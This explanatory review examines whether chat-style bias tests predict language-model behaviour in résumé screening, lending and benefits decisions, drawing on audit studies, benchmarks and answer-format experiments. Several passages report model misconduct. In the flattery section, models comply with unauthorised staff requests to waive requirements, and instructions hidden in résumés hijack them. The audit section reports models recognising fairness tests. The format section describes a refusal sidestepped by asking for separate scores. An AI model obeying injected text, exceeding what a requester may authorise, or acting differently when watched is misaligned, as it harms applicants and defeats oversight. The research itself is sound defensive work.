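# Do failures of general chat assistants predict failures in hiring, credit and benefits decisions?

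## Chat assistants, decision pipelines and how screening is tested

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model trained to converse helpfully with the public. The companies that make these models also sell access to them for use in other software, so an employer, a lender or a benefits office can use the same model to score résumés, recommend loans or rank requests for aid. A decision pipeline is the full sequence of software and human steps, at least one of them done by a language model, that turns applications into decisions.

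Researchers often judge models by chat-style tests, which are short tests outside any real task, such as a question that invites a stereotype or asks the model about its own fairness. Such a test has predictive validity to the extent that its score forecasts the behaviour people care about, which here is how the model treats applicants. A conversation may reveal little about that, because the model works under very different conditions when it assesses applicants.

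Automated screening is already common, at least in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably let software make some decisions alone. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers mostly use the tools early, before any human contact, for graduate schemes and jobs that attract many applicants. In one example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The ICO looked at all kinds of automated tools, including personality tests and games, so its findings do not show how many employers use a language model.

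### From conversation to component

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models as résumé screeners, using a set-up that had very little in common with a chat conversation. Every model received the same fixed instruction to act as an HR hiring manager, read one job posting and one candidate profile, and reply with exactly one lowercase word, yes or no. A program then searched the reply for the first "yes" or "no" and ignored everything else.

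A chat user who gets a strange answer can complain, rephrase the question or ask for reasons, and the next reply takes the complaint into account. An applicant can't do this because they never see the exchange. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) lists a right for UK applicants to contest an automated decision and ask for a human review. But applicants can use this right only after they are rejected and only if they know that software rejected them, and most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too vague to tell them.

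Decision pipelines can also repeat a small bias across many cases. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes the model as a decision node that a workflow calls repeatedly, with no person reading every case. Nobody would notice a bias of two percentage points in a conversation, but in a pool of 10,000 applicants split evenly between two groups, it means about 100 fewer callbacks for one group.

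### One résumé, from intake to human review

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, lay out a reference design for a résumé screener. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a similar process from the employer's side, and Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a small working version for teaching applications in Texas. Combining the three gives a typical route for one résumé:

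1. The applicant uploads a résumé and answers fixed questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country. Ordinary software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. No language model is involved yet.
2. Software extracts the text. Her name comes along with her qualifications, and so does anything else she typed, including instructions aimed at the machine.
3. Software joins the job requirements, the screening rules and her text into one prompt. A careful design also states who is making the request and what that person may change.
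4. The model acts. In the Texas version it read the job description, the résumé and an interview transcript, then wrote a summary and gave scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and an overall recommendation.
5. Software compares the score with a pass mark. In the ICO's case, applicants below the mark get a pre-written rejection email and the rest go into a ranked list.
6. Hiring managers interview people from the top of the list.
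7. The system stores the score, the stated reasons and any exception that somebody authorised.

The model does one step out of seven, and the steps around it determine much of the outcome, including the choice of pass mark. Roy and colleagues found that the pass mark that best matched a model's own yes-or-no recommendations ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 across four models. An employer who swapped one model for another and left the mark at 60 would change who gets through. In the Texas data, Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, now an old model, gave the top score more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white ones, but white applicants passed more often when the pass mark was 4. The sample was too small to be sure of these differences.

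Human reviewers will probably catch a score that is too high, at the interview if not before, but they may never take a second look at one that is too low. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that sorts candidates into red, amber and green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The same report cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

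### What chat failures would look like in screening

Stereotyping is the chat failure with the most obvious counterpart in screening. A chat assistant might always make the surgeon a man in its stories, while a screening model would give the same résumé a lower score under a different name.

Invented facts are the next closest parallel between chat and screening failures. A chat assistant may make up a citation, and a screener may credit a candidate with a qualification that her résumé lacks. Roy and colleagues deleted required qualifications from résumés that had met every requirement, then asked four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing qualifications. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed, but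 it still shortlisted every version every time.

Flattery, the habit of agreeing with whoever is asking, can also occur in a pipeline with no chat user, because staff make requests of the model. For example, a recruiter can ask it to waive a requirement that only an administrator may waive. Without safeguards, the models in the same experiments went along with about 65% of such unauthorised requests. A related weakness, obeying text that the model should only read, was worse, and instructions hidden in the résumé itself succeeded about 96% of the time. Explicit permission rules and clear marking of outside text could bring those rates down to 1% and below 6% respectively, though the protection varied by model.

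A refusal in chat is visible and mildly annoying, but in a system that expects yes or no it is a missing value, and an employer's software still has to do something with that applicant. Gao and colleagues recorded replies containing neither "yes" nor "no" as failures and dropped them. That is reasonable for their purposes, but an audit that does this cannot show whether the model refuses more often for one group.

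These failures also do different kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a model depicts a group in a demeaning or narrow way, and allocative harm occurs when somebody loses an interview, a loan or a benefit. Roy and colleagues measure the two separately, and they object that audits often report which groups a model associates with which occupations without showing that this affects decisions. The objection is fair. A model could write clichéd stories about nurses and still score nurses' résumés evenly, since a résumé offers far better information than a name. A model that is polite about everyone could also advance one group less often.

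### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that chat failures predict screening failures could mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The claim that chat failures predict pipeline failures could mean that the models that rank worst in chat also rank worst in the pipeline. Testing this requires scores from both settings for a fair number of models. An employer choosing between suppliers would want it to be true, because a cheap chat test could then replace an expensive trial.

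It could be a claim about direction, meaning that a model shows the same failure in the same direction in chat and in decisions. For example, if its chat answers favour men, its shortlists also favour men. This matters most to someone who has already picked a model. The claim is false if, say, a model's chat output states that it will treat all borrowers alike, but the model then gives Black borrowers lower scores.

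It could also be a claim that something inside the model causes both failures, so fixing one should reduce the other. Neither of the other two claims establishes this.

Suppose every model favoured men in its stories and women in its shortlists, and the models with the strongest stereotypes also had the largest shortlist gaps. Ranking the models by their stereotypes would then correctly rank them by the size of their shortlist gaps, but a prediction that the shortlists would also favour men would be wrong for every model. The two biases might still have a common cause, for instance if training against stereotypes did too little in the stories and overcorrected in the shortlists.

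In screening tests alone, with no chat test involved, Gao and colleagues found that the more a model favours white names relative to other models, the more it tends to favour male names. They suspect a shared cause in the later stages of training but did not test for one. However, the direction of the racial gap changed between generations of OpenAI models, so an earlier model's result was not a reliable guide to a later one's. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points; GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points; and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no detectable gap.

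### The audit study and its human baselines

The standard method for testing decision pipelines comes from research on human employers. In an audit study, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to race, gender or another trait, and compare the outcomes. Early American researchers sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, note that two actors are never truly identical, that they know what the study is about and may act accordingly, and that they are expensive. Paper applications avoid all three problems, and British researchers had been using them since around 1970.

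Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four résumés to each employer, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. The 3.20-point difference was about as large as the gain from eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

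For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the larger modern benchmark, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 big companies, with up to four Black and white pairs per job. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 points after statistical controls. The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. Men and women fared equally on average only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Park and Oh (2025) pooled 37 American audits and likewise found no significant gender discrimination overall, but considerable variation by occupation.

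So there is no single human figure to compare a model with. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36,880 applications from 2016 and 2017, in which Black men trailed white men by 5.1 points for management jobs and 1.7 for office support. In their account, gaps are wider where hiring depends on subjective judgement and narrower where employers can check credentials. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no significant differences between occupations, but they had about an eighth as many applications and a narrower range of jobs. If Braun and colleagues are right, even human bias varies in size from one task to the next.

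The quantity that all these studies compare is the callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of being advanced to the next stage:

callback gap = (white callback rate − Black callback rate) × 100

When every application has a twin, the formula simplifies. A pair in which both twins get a yes adds equally to both rates and cancels out. So does a pair with two noes. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named twin advances, c the number in which only the Black-named twin does, and N the number of all pairs. Then:

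callback gap = 100 × (b − c) / N

GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs in the Gao and colleagues audit. It gave both twins the same answer in all but 1,396 of them, and those split 953 to 443. The difference is 510, and 510 divided by 24,024 gives the 2.12 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired answers, also uses only the split pairs: it divides (|b − c| − 1)² by b + c. Here the result is about 186, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (The paper says this model exceeded the human gap, which it puts at 1.6 points. Against the 2.1 that Kline and colleagues give as their headline, the two are level.)

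Human data show the same pattern. In 1,166 of the advertisements that Bertrand and Mullainathan tabulated, employers treated applicants equally, nearly always by calling none of them. The evidence of discrimination comes from the other 157, where employers favoured white names in 111 cases and Black names in 46.

Names can still have an effect when the average gap is zero, because b and c can both be large and cancel out. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between two categories of Indian surname, but GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened IT résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy".

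Applying the method to models instead of employers lets a researcher run tens of thousands of pairs and check whether the model detects the cue at all. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to name each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. They still advise auditing each application of a model separately, since results may change with the task and the pool of candidates.

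The method also has a weakness when a model ranks identical applications side by side, because the model can see the whole experiment. An employer in 2001 received only two or four test résumés among many real ones. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five current models such sets and later asked them, in an open question, what the request had been for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, even when the applications differed only in a hobby, and they ranked every such set as a tie. Forbidding ties does not fix the problem. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models tied at least 94% of pairs when they could; when they had to choose, they mostly picked whichever candidate came first. Under forced choice, minority candidates were selected at only 0.39 times the comparison group's rate, which looks like severe discrimination, but the gap disappeared once ties were allowed.

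An audit that transparent is close to a chat-style test. Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this by mixing names across applications of varying quality, so that no single prompt looked like an experiment, and estimating the effect of the names over many prompts. In that version, only 2% of the models' responses included an unsolicited remark that the prompt was a fairness test.

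## Whether chat-style bias tests predict behaviour on real tasks

Doubts about bias tests are older than chat assistants. Earlier language software stored each word as a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and words that people use in similar ways received similar numbers. The usual bias test for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), checks whether, for example, male words lie closer to career words and female words lie closer to family words. For any one word w and two sets of comparison words A and B, it computes:

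s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The test adds up s(w) over the male words and subtracts the total for the female words.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a better WEAT score leads to a fairer product. They deliberately increased or reduced the bias in word embeddings, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They measured each embedding's WEAT score, put the embedding into an application and measured how the application's errors differed between groups. One application worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the two measures had no correlation or a negative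 one in most conditions, and a moderately high correlation in a handful.

### Short tests and realistic writing

Embeddings of that kind are old technology now, but Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, found much the same with seven chat-style models. In one of their short tests, a model reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", says who "he" is, and then does the same with "she" in place of "he". Another test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to male and female words after "accountant is".

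The realistic tasks asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of an imaginary software user, and a short reading exercise for someone learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts for each of 40 occupations and counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman. They then applied the same three formulas to the short tests and the writing tasks. Here m and f are the male and female shares for an occupation, and s and a are the shares that fit and contradict the usual stereotype (in the pronoun test, the probabilities of a correct answer in the two versions of the sentence):

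skew = average of (m − f)

neutrality = average of |m − f|

stereotype = average of (s − a)

A model that made every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman would have a skew of 0 across those two jobs, because the opposite skews cancel out, but a neutrality score of 1, the worst possible. The use of different metrics doesn't explain the mismatch between tests and tasks here, though researchers had often blamed it for earlier mismatches.

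Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short measures. It was the least biased in only two of the nine realistic comparisons, which covered three writing tasks, each scored with three formulas. Picking a size at random would be right in three of the nine on average. The short measures and realistic comparisons were similarly inconsistent for the four Google models in the study. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so even a realistic test on bedtime stories would not have helped someone who needed a model to write user profiles.

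The study covered only gender and occupation, and its seven models from two families are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Writing a story is also quite different from assessing an applicant. But the result counts against choosing a hiring model by a cheap general test, because these tests failed to predict behaviour even on tasks that involved the same jobs, genders and formulas.

### What the bias benchmarks measure

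A short test may fail to predict bias because it mostly measures something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions and scoring). They dropped eight that barely separated the models or depended heavily on formatting, ranked the models on each of the rest, and checked how far the rankings agreed. Rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but correlations between bias benchmarks were often near zero or negative. A benchmark's ranking for gender bias was more similar to its ranking for racial bias than to another benchmark's ranking for gender bias.

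Scores on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) may reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy had an average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ scores will probably rise whether or not they treat applicants more fairly.

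Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks a model to use details such as age, education, race and gender to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000. A model whose guesses reflect real inequality more accurately may show larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score. Some safety tests did measure what their names suggest. For example, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, clearly belonged with other tests of the same behaviour.

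Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement does not make every bias test a bad one, since bias may come in several unrelated kinds. Still, it limits how many of the tests can be useful for any one purpose. Suppose two tests rank a set of models in completely unrelated ways, so that the correlation between them is 0. Their correlations with a third ranking of the same models, such as a ranking by callback gap, must then satisfy:

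a² + b² ≤ 1

If two bias tests are uncorrelated with each other and one has a correlation of 0.9 with the gap in callback rates between groups, the other's correlation with that gap can't exceed 0.44. So one of today's bias tests might predict hiring behaviour very well, but they can't all predict it that well.

### Passing the direct test

GPT-4 showed little bias when researchers tested it directly. In BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also wrote about different social groups in a similar tone and treated them almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then tested it and seven other models indirectly.

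Their word association test imitates a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model gets a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and writes one label after each word. For each label, the researchers calculate the share of its words that fit the stereotype. The score is the sum of the two shares minus 1, so 0 is neutral and 1 is a perfect stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

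A second test measured bias in the models' decisions. GPT-4, for example, wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and one for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. Across the eight models, decisions were significantly biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, mostly against the marginalised group, although the biases were weaker than in the word test.

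The earlier version of the work, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports how well the associations predicted the decisions. The researchers repeatedly had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, so that each decision had its own association score. A one-point rise in the score, from neutral to fully stereotyped, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. That would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

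This is evidence that chat-style tests can predict biased decisions, but the conditions made a link more likely. GPT-4 could see its own word pairings when it made the decision, and the researchers had written the decisions to match the associations. The analysis also covered only one model. Across all eight models, the larger ones tended to have stronger associations but not more biased decisions, though the two with the weakest associations also had the least biased decisions. GPT-4's decisions were also less biased when it answered yes or no about one person instead of comparing two. Many résumé screeners, including those that Gao and colleagues tested, give a yes or no on one person at a time.

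Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, repeated both tests on ten models with medical subjects, and their results are hard to interpret. They report in the abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. But their odds ratios for DeepSeek-Chat are below 1 in all six categories, and as low as 0.055 for gender, which would mean that stronger associations went with *fewer* discriminatory choices. They suggest that blatant bias triggers the model's safety training, but a coding mistake could produce the same numbers.

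The word test's averages by topic were also a poor guide to which topics had the most biased decisions. Socioeconomic status had one of the strongest associations (0.56) but the least biased decisions (0.12), while religion had a weak association (0.18) and the most biased decisions (0.40).

More recent models still form these associations, although some do so much less when they reason before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 with its reasoning mode on. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, which answers directly. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 without, 0.491 with) or Llama 3.3 70B (0.462 without, 0.461 with).

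The same model can score quite differently on the same test depending on whether reasoning is on. An employer might see a good result for a model with reasoning on, then turn reasoning off to save money across thousands of applications. Apsel and Jones tested only associations, so it is unclear whether reasoning improves decisions as much.

### Dialect

Models can also describe a group positively but judge its members negatively. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English and examined what they inferred about the writer. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models produced fairly positive stereotypes when the researchers named African Americans outright, but made negative judgements when only the dialect hinted at race. The contrast was especially strong in models trained on human feedback, such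 as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

Newer models still show bias against African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in the dialect as significantly less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers less hireable, significantly so for 14 models. The effects were much more uniform than when a name was the only cue to race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that models from ten institutional and national settings linked the dialect with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", though that study measured word probabilities, not decisions.

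*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* argues that African American English has consistent rules of its own and that linguistics gives no grounds for the lower ratings. An employer might object that a dialect, unlike a name, is part of the writing, and that writing style is fair to judge. That objection has some force for a job that involves writing formal letters, but very little for a warehouse job. An audit that only swaps names would miss this problem, which is more likely to appear with interview transcripts, cover letters or a benefits applicant's account of her situation than with résumés, which most people write in standard English.

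### Asking a model about itself

The easiest chat-style test to run is to ask a model how it will behave. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Each model answered a questionnaire about its attitudes and intentions for a specific task, then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The tasks tested flattery, honesty about confidence, risk-taking in a card game, and the kind of word association that Bai and colleagues used. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and correlated its answers with its behaviour across those runs. A positive correlation means that in runs where a model reported a tendency more strongly, it also tended to show it more strongly in the task.

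| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Flattery | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The column for separate conversations is the relevant one for hiring, because a screening system doesn't normally include a fairness questionnaire before each résumé. For flattery, the link disappeared when the model could no longer see its earlier answers, which suggests that those answers had influenced its later ones.

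For word association, the link was negative in both cases. When a model stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its pairings tended to be more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice, and suspect that the same training shaped both the stated intention and the pairings. The correlations are across different settings of one model, so they don't show that models with stronger stated intentions are more biased than other models. They also don't show that telling a model to be fair would make it more biased. But a model's stated intention to be fair is clearly poor evidence that its output will be fair.

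Two remedies did not help. General personality questionnaires, which are popular in research on language models, predicted nothing. Giving the models detailed characters to play mostly made their self-descriptions more consistent, but hardly changed the link with word association (−0.63). Kocielnik and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jung and colleagues, in which scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality had a weak or even negative relation to behaviour in practice.

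### Evidence that bias carries over

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) found very strong correlations in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They argue that earlier negative results gave people a false sense of security. Most of those results came from older types of model that developers had retrained for a task, but many companies today just write a prompt instead.

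They used 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, the source of the physician and secretary example. First they measured which of the two occupations a model considered the more probable answer. Then they turned the same sentences into multiple-choice questions and read the model's written reply. For each occupation they calculated:

selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate with a female pronoun

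They did this for 40 occupations in both versions and correlated the two sets of numbers within each model. The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. It was at least 0.97 when the models reasoned step by step. When the team gave one of the Llama models up to 100 worked examples, it was at least 0.90, even if the examples were chosen to contradict stereotypes. On a set of BBQ questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but it could be as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. A related study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found that the correlation for gender stayed strong even when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased.

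The bias in both versions of the task may also have a common cause. Sivakumar and colleagues found very similar activity across the two versions in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. When they adjusted the most biased heads, the bias fell somewhat. They call this an initial exploration and claim only a correlation.

These results conflict less with Lum and colleagues' findings than they seem to, mainly because Sivakumar and colleagues compared two very similar tasks. Both use WinoBias sentences, and Lum and colleagues would count both as short, artificial tests. The correlation of 0.94 is evidence that a stereotype persists when the measure changes from a probability to a multiple-choice answer, but not that it persists when the task is a bedtime story, let alone a résumé. Bai and colleagues studied an intermediate case, association and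 decision tests with matching subjects but different tasks, and found a moderate link between them.

The choice of metric explains only part of the difference. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same metric for both versions, while many earlier studies used two unrelated ones, which can hide a real link. But Lum and colleagues also kept their formulas the same and still found no agreement. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Similarly, the larger Llama model's average selection bias fell from 22% to 10% under a plain prompt, while the correlation stayed at 0.94.

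The two studies also differ in that Lum and colleagues compared models with each other, while Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model. A correlation across occupations will be high if a model leans male for carpenters and female for nurses in both versions, even if every other model does the same. It can therefore show which way a model leans for each occupation, but it gives almost no help in deciding which model to buy.

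The published averages allow a rough check on that point. The zero-shot rows for Mistral and the smaller Llama are identical, which looks like a copying error, so the results with a few worked examples in the prompt are safer:

| Model | Average selection bias before prompting | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
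| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

The larger Llama was the least biased of the four models both times, so a buyer looking for the best one would have chosen correctly. But the smaller Llama went from most biased to second least, and the rank correlation across the four models is only 0.4.

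## How the required form of the answer changes behaviour

When it is unclear whether a candidate suits a job, a chat assistant can hedge, ask what the job involves or decline to judge. A screening system usually accepts only a yes, a no or a number, so the people using it don't see the model's uncertainty. This affects how well failures in chat predict failures in screening, because much of what people regard as good behaviour in chat consists of hedges, questions and refusals.

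### How software restricts the answer

The simplest way to get an answer in a required form is to ask for it in the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran ended their prompts for single applications with "Only return the integer, with no explanation or reasoning", and retried once if their software could not read the reply. Across the whole study, only 0.4% of replies were still unreadable after the retry. Another method is the function call, in which the developer gives the model a form to fill in, for example with one field that takes a 1 or a 0.

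The strictest method is constrained decoding. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one. Under constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

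Suppose a model would start its reply with "I" 90% of the time (as in "I can't tell without seeing her licence"), "yes" 6% of the time and "no" 4% of the time. If the software allows only "yes" and "no", their probabilities become 60% and 40%. Many systems always take the most probable token, so this applicant gets a yes, which looks the same as a confident yes in the employer's records.

Adding a "can't tell" option may not solve the problem. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three small Qwen3 models to choose one of ten software tools for a request, or to answer "None" if no tool fitted. Constrained decoding limited their output to the ten names and "None". Compared with letting the models write freely, this significantly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points. It did not significantly raise that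 share in any combination. The models did get better at picking the right tool when there was one.

Part of that effect came from the limit on answer length. For the smallest model working in Korean, a one-line limit lowered the score by 20.0 points, and blocking the other tokens recovered 19.5. Most of the answers that blocking corrected had been unreadable, so blocking mainly repaired the output and did not improve the model's judgement. These models are very small by current standards, and a large one may do much better, but an employer who adds "refer to a human" to the allowed answers should check that the model uses it.

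A change of format can also remove a refusal. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), Claude refused to compare job candidates, so the researchers asked it to score each candidate separately from 1 to 5 and compared the scores themselves. A model that declines to choose between two people in chat may therefore still give an employer scores that rank them.

### Multiple choice and free text

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how far the form of the answer affects scores on standard tests. Five models answered the same 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text:

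| Test | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Resistance to flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points with the form of the answer, and the best model changed too. On the flattery questions, which test how readily a model agrees with its users, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% in free text.

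It isn't clear how much the models' behaviour changed, because the scoring method changed along with the format. A program graded the multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with a key, while another language model judged the free text. If that judge was more lenient than the key, free-text scores would be higher even if the answers were no better. A second model checked 30 of the free-text answers on BBQ and found no lenient grades, but 30 is a small sample. Separating the effect of format from that of scoring would require grading both formats the same way, ideally by people who don't know which model wrote each answer. The scoring method can matter this much. On a test of refusals, Gringras found that a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

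The main part of the study, with 60,112 evaluations of six models, tested scaffolds, which are software around a model that splits a task, adds steps or combines several model calls. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, called map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Gringras built the test software largely with Opus, one of the models tested, but the fall was still 5.6 points with Opus left out.

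Answer format explains part of that fall. When the model split a multiple-choice question into parts, the parts usually lacked the answer options and so became open questions. In a smaller test on BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

The average also doesn't show that some models changed in opposite directions. In the flattery questions, a user describes himself and his opinions and then asks for the model's view. Opus's share of independent answers to these questions fell from 49.0% in the plain test to 32.2% in the map-reduce scaffold, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. This cut Opus's lead from 38 points to 2.4.

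A scaffold meant to make answers safer added a second call in which the same model criticised its first answer, looking for bias and other faults. This raised accuracy slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on BBQ questions where the passage doesn't give the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage clearly does. The equivalent mistake in hiring would be to overlook a qualification that is plainly on the résumé.

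### Ratings, decisions and rankings of applicants

None of those questions involved real applications, but Vohra and Ravikiran tested how format affects decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They were following up a charitable-aid benchmark in which models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking claimants side by side. If that reversal were general, an audit in one format could produce the wrong result for a system that uses another.

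Researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 basic applications in each of three fields and presented each application under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. For each field and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of these 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

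In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale but shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often. The margin of error on the shortlisting gap runs from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often, which rules out, for these models and applications, a gap as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among American employers.

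Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the method behind the null result could detect a real effect by adding gaps of known size to the triage rankings and running the same analysis. It estimated gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48, respectively. These estimates are close, but only the two larger gaps were clearly distinguishable from zero, so the check shows that the method can detect large gaps but not that it can detect small ones.

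The researchers added a larger hiring sample after seeing that their first ranking estimate was imprecise, and this sample gives better evidence on small disparities. It puts any penalty for Black applicants at no more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four, below the 0.067 places that the aid benchmark had reported for Asian claimants. The ranking tests could not reliably detect penalties smaller than 0.132 places in lending or 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty of the size found in the aid benchmark.

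The result also covers only names, so it can't rule out bias against a dialect, for example. And 12 applications per field is a small number. If most were clearly strong or clearly weak, few were close enough to the cutoff for a name to change a yes to a no.

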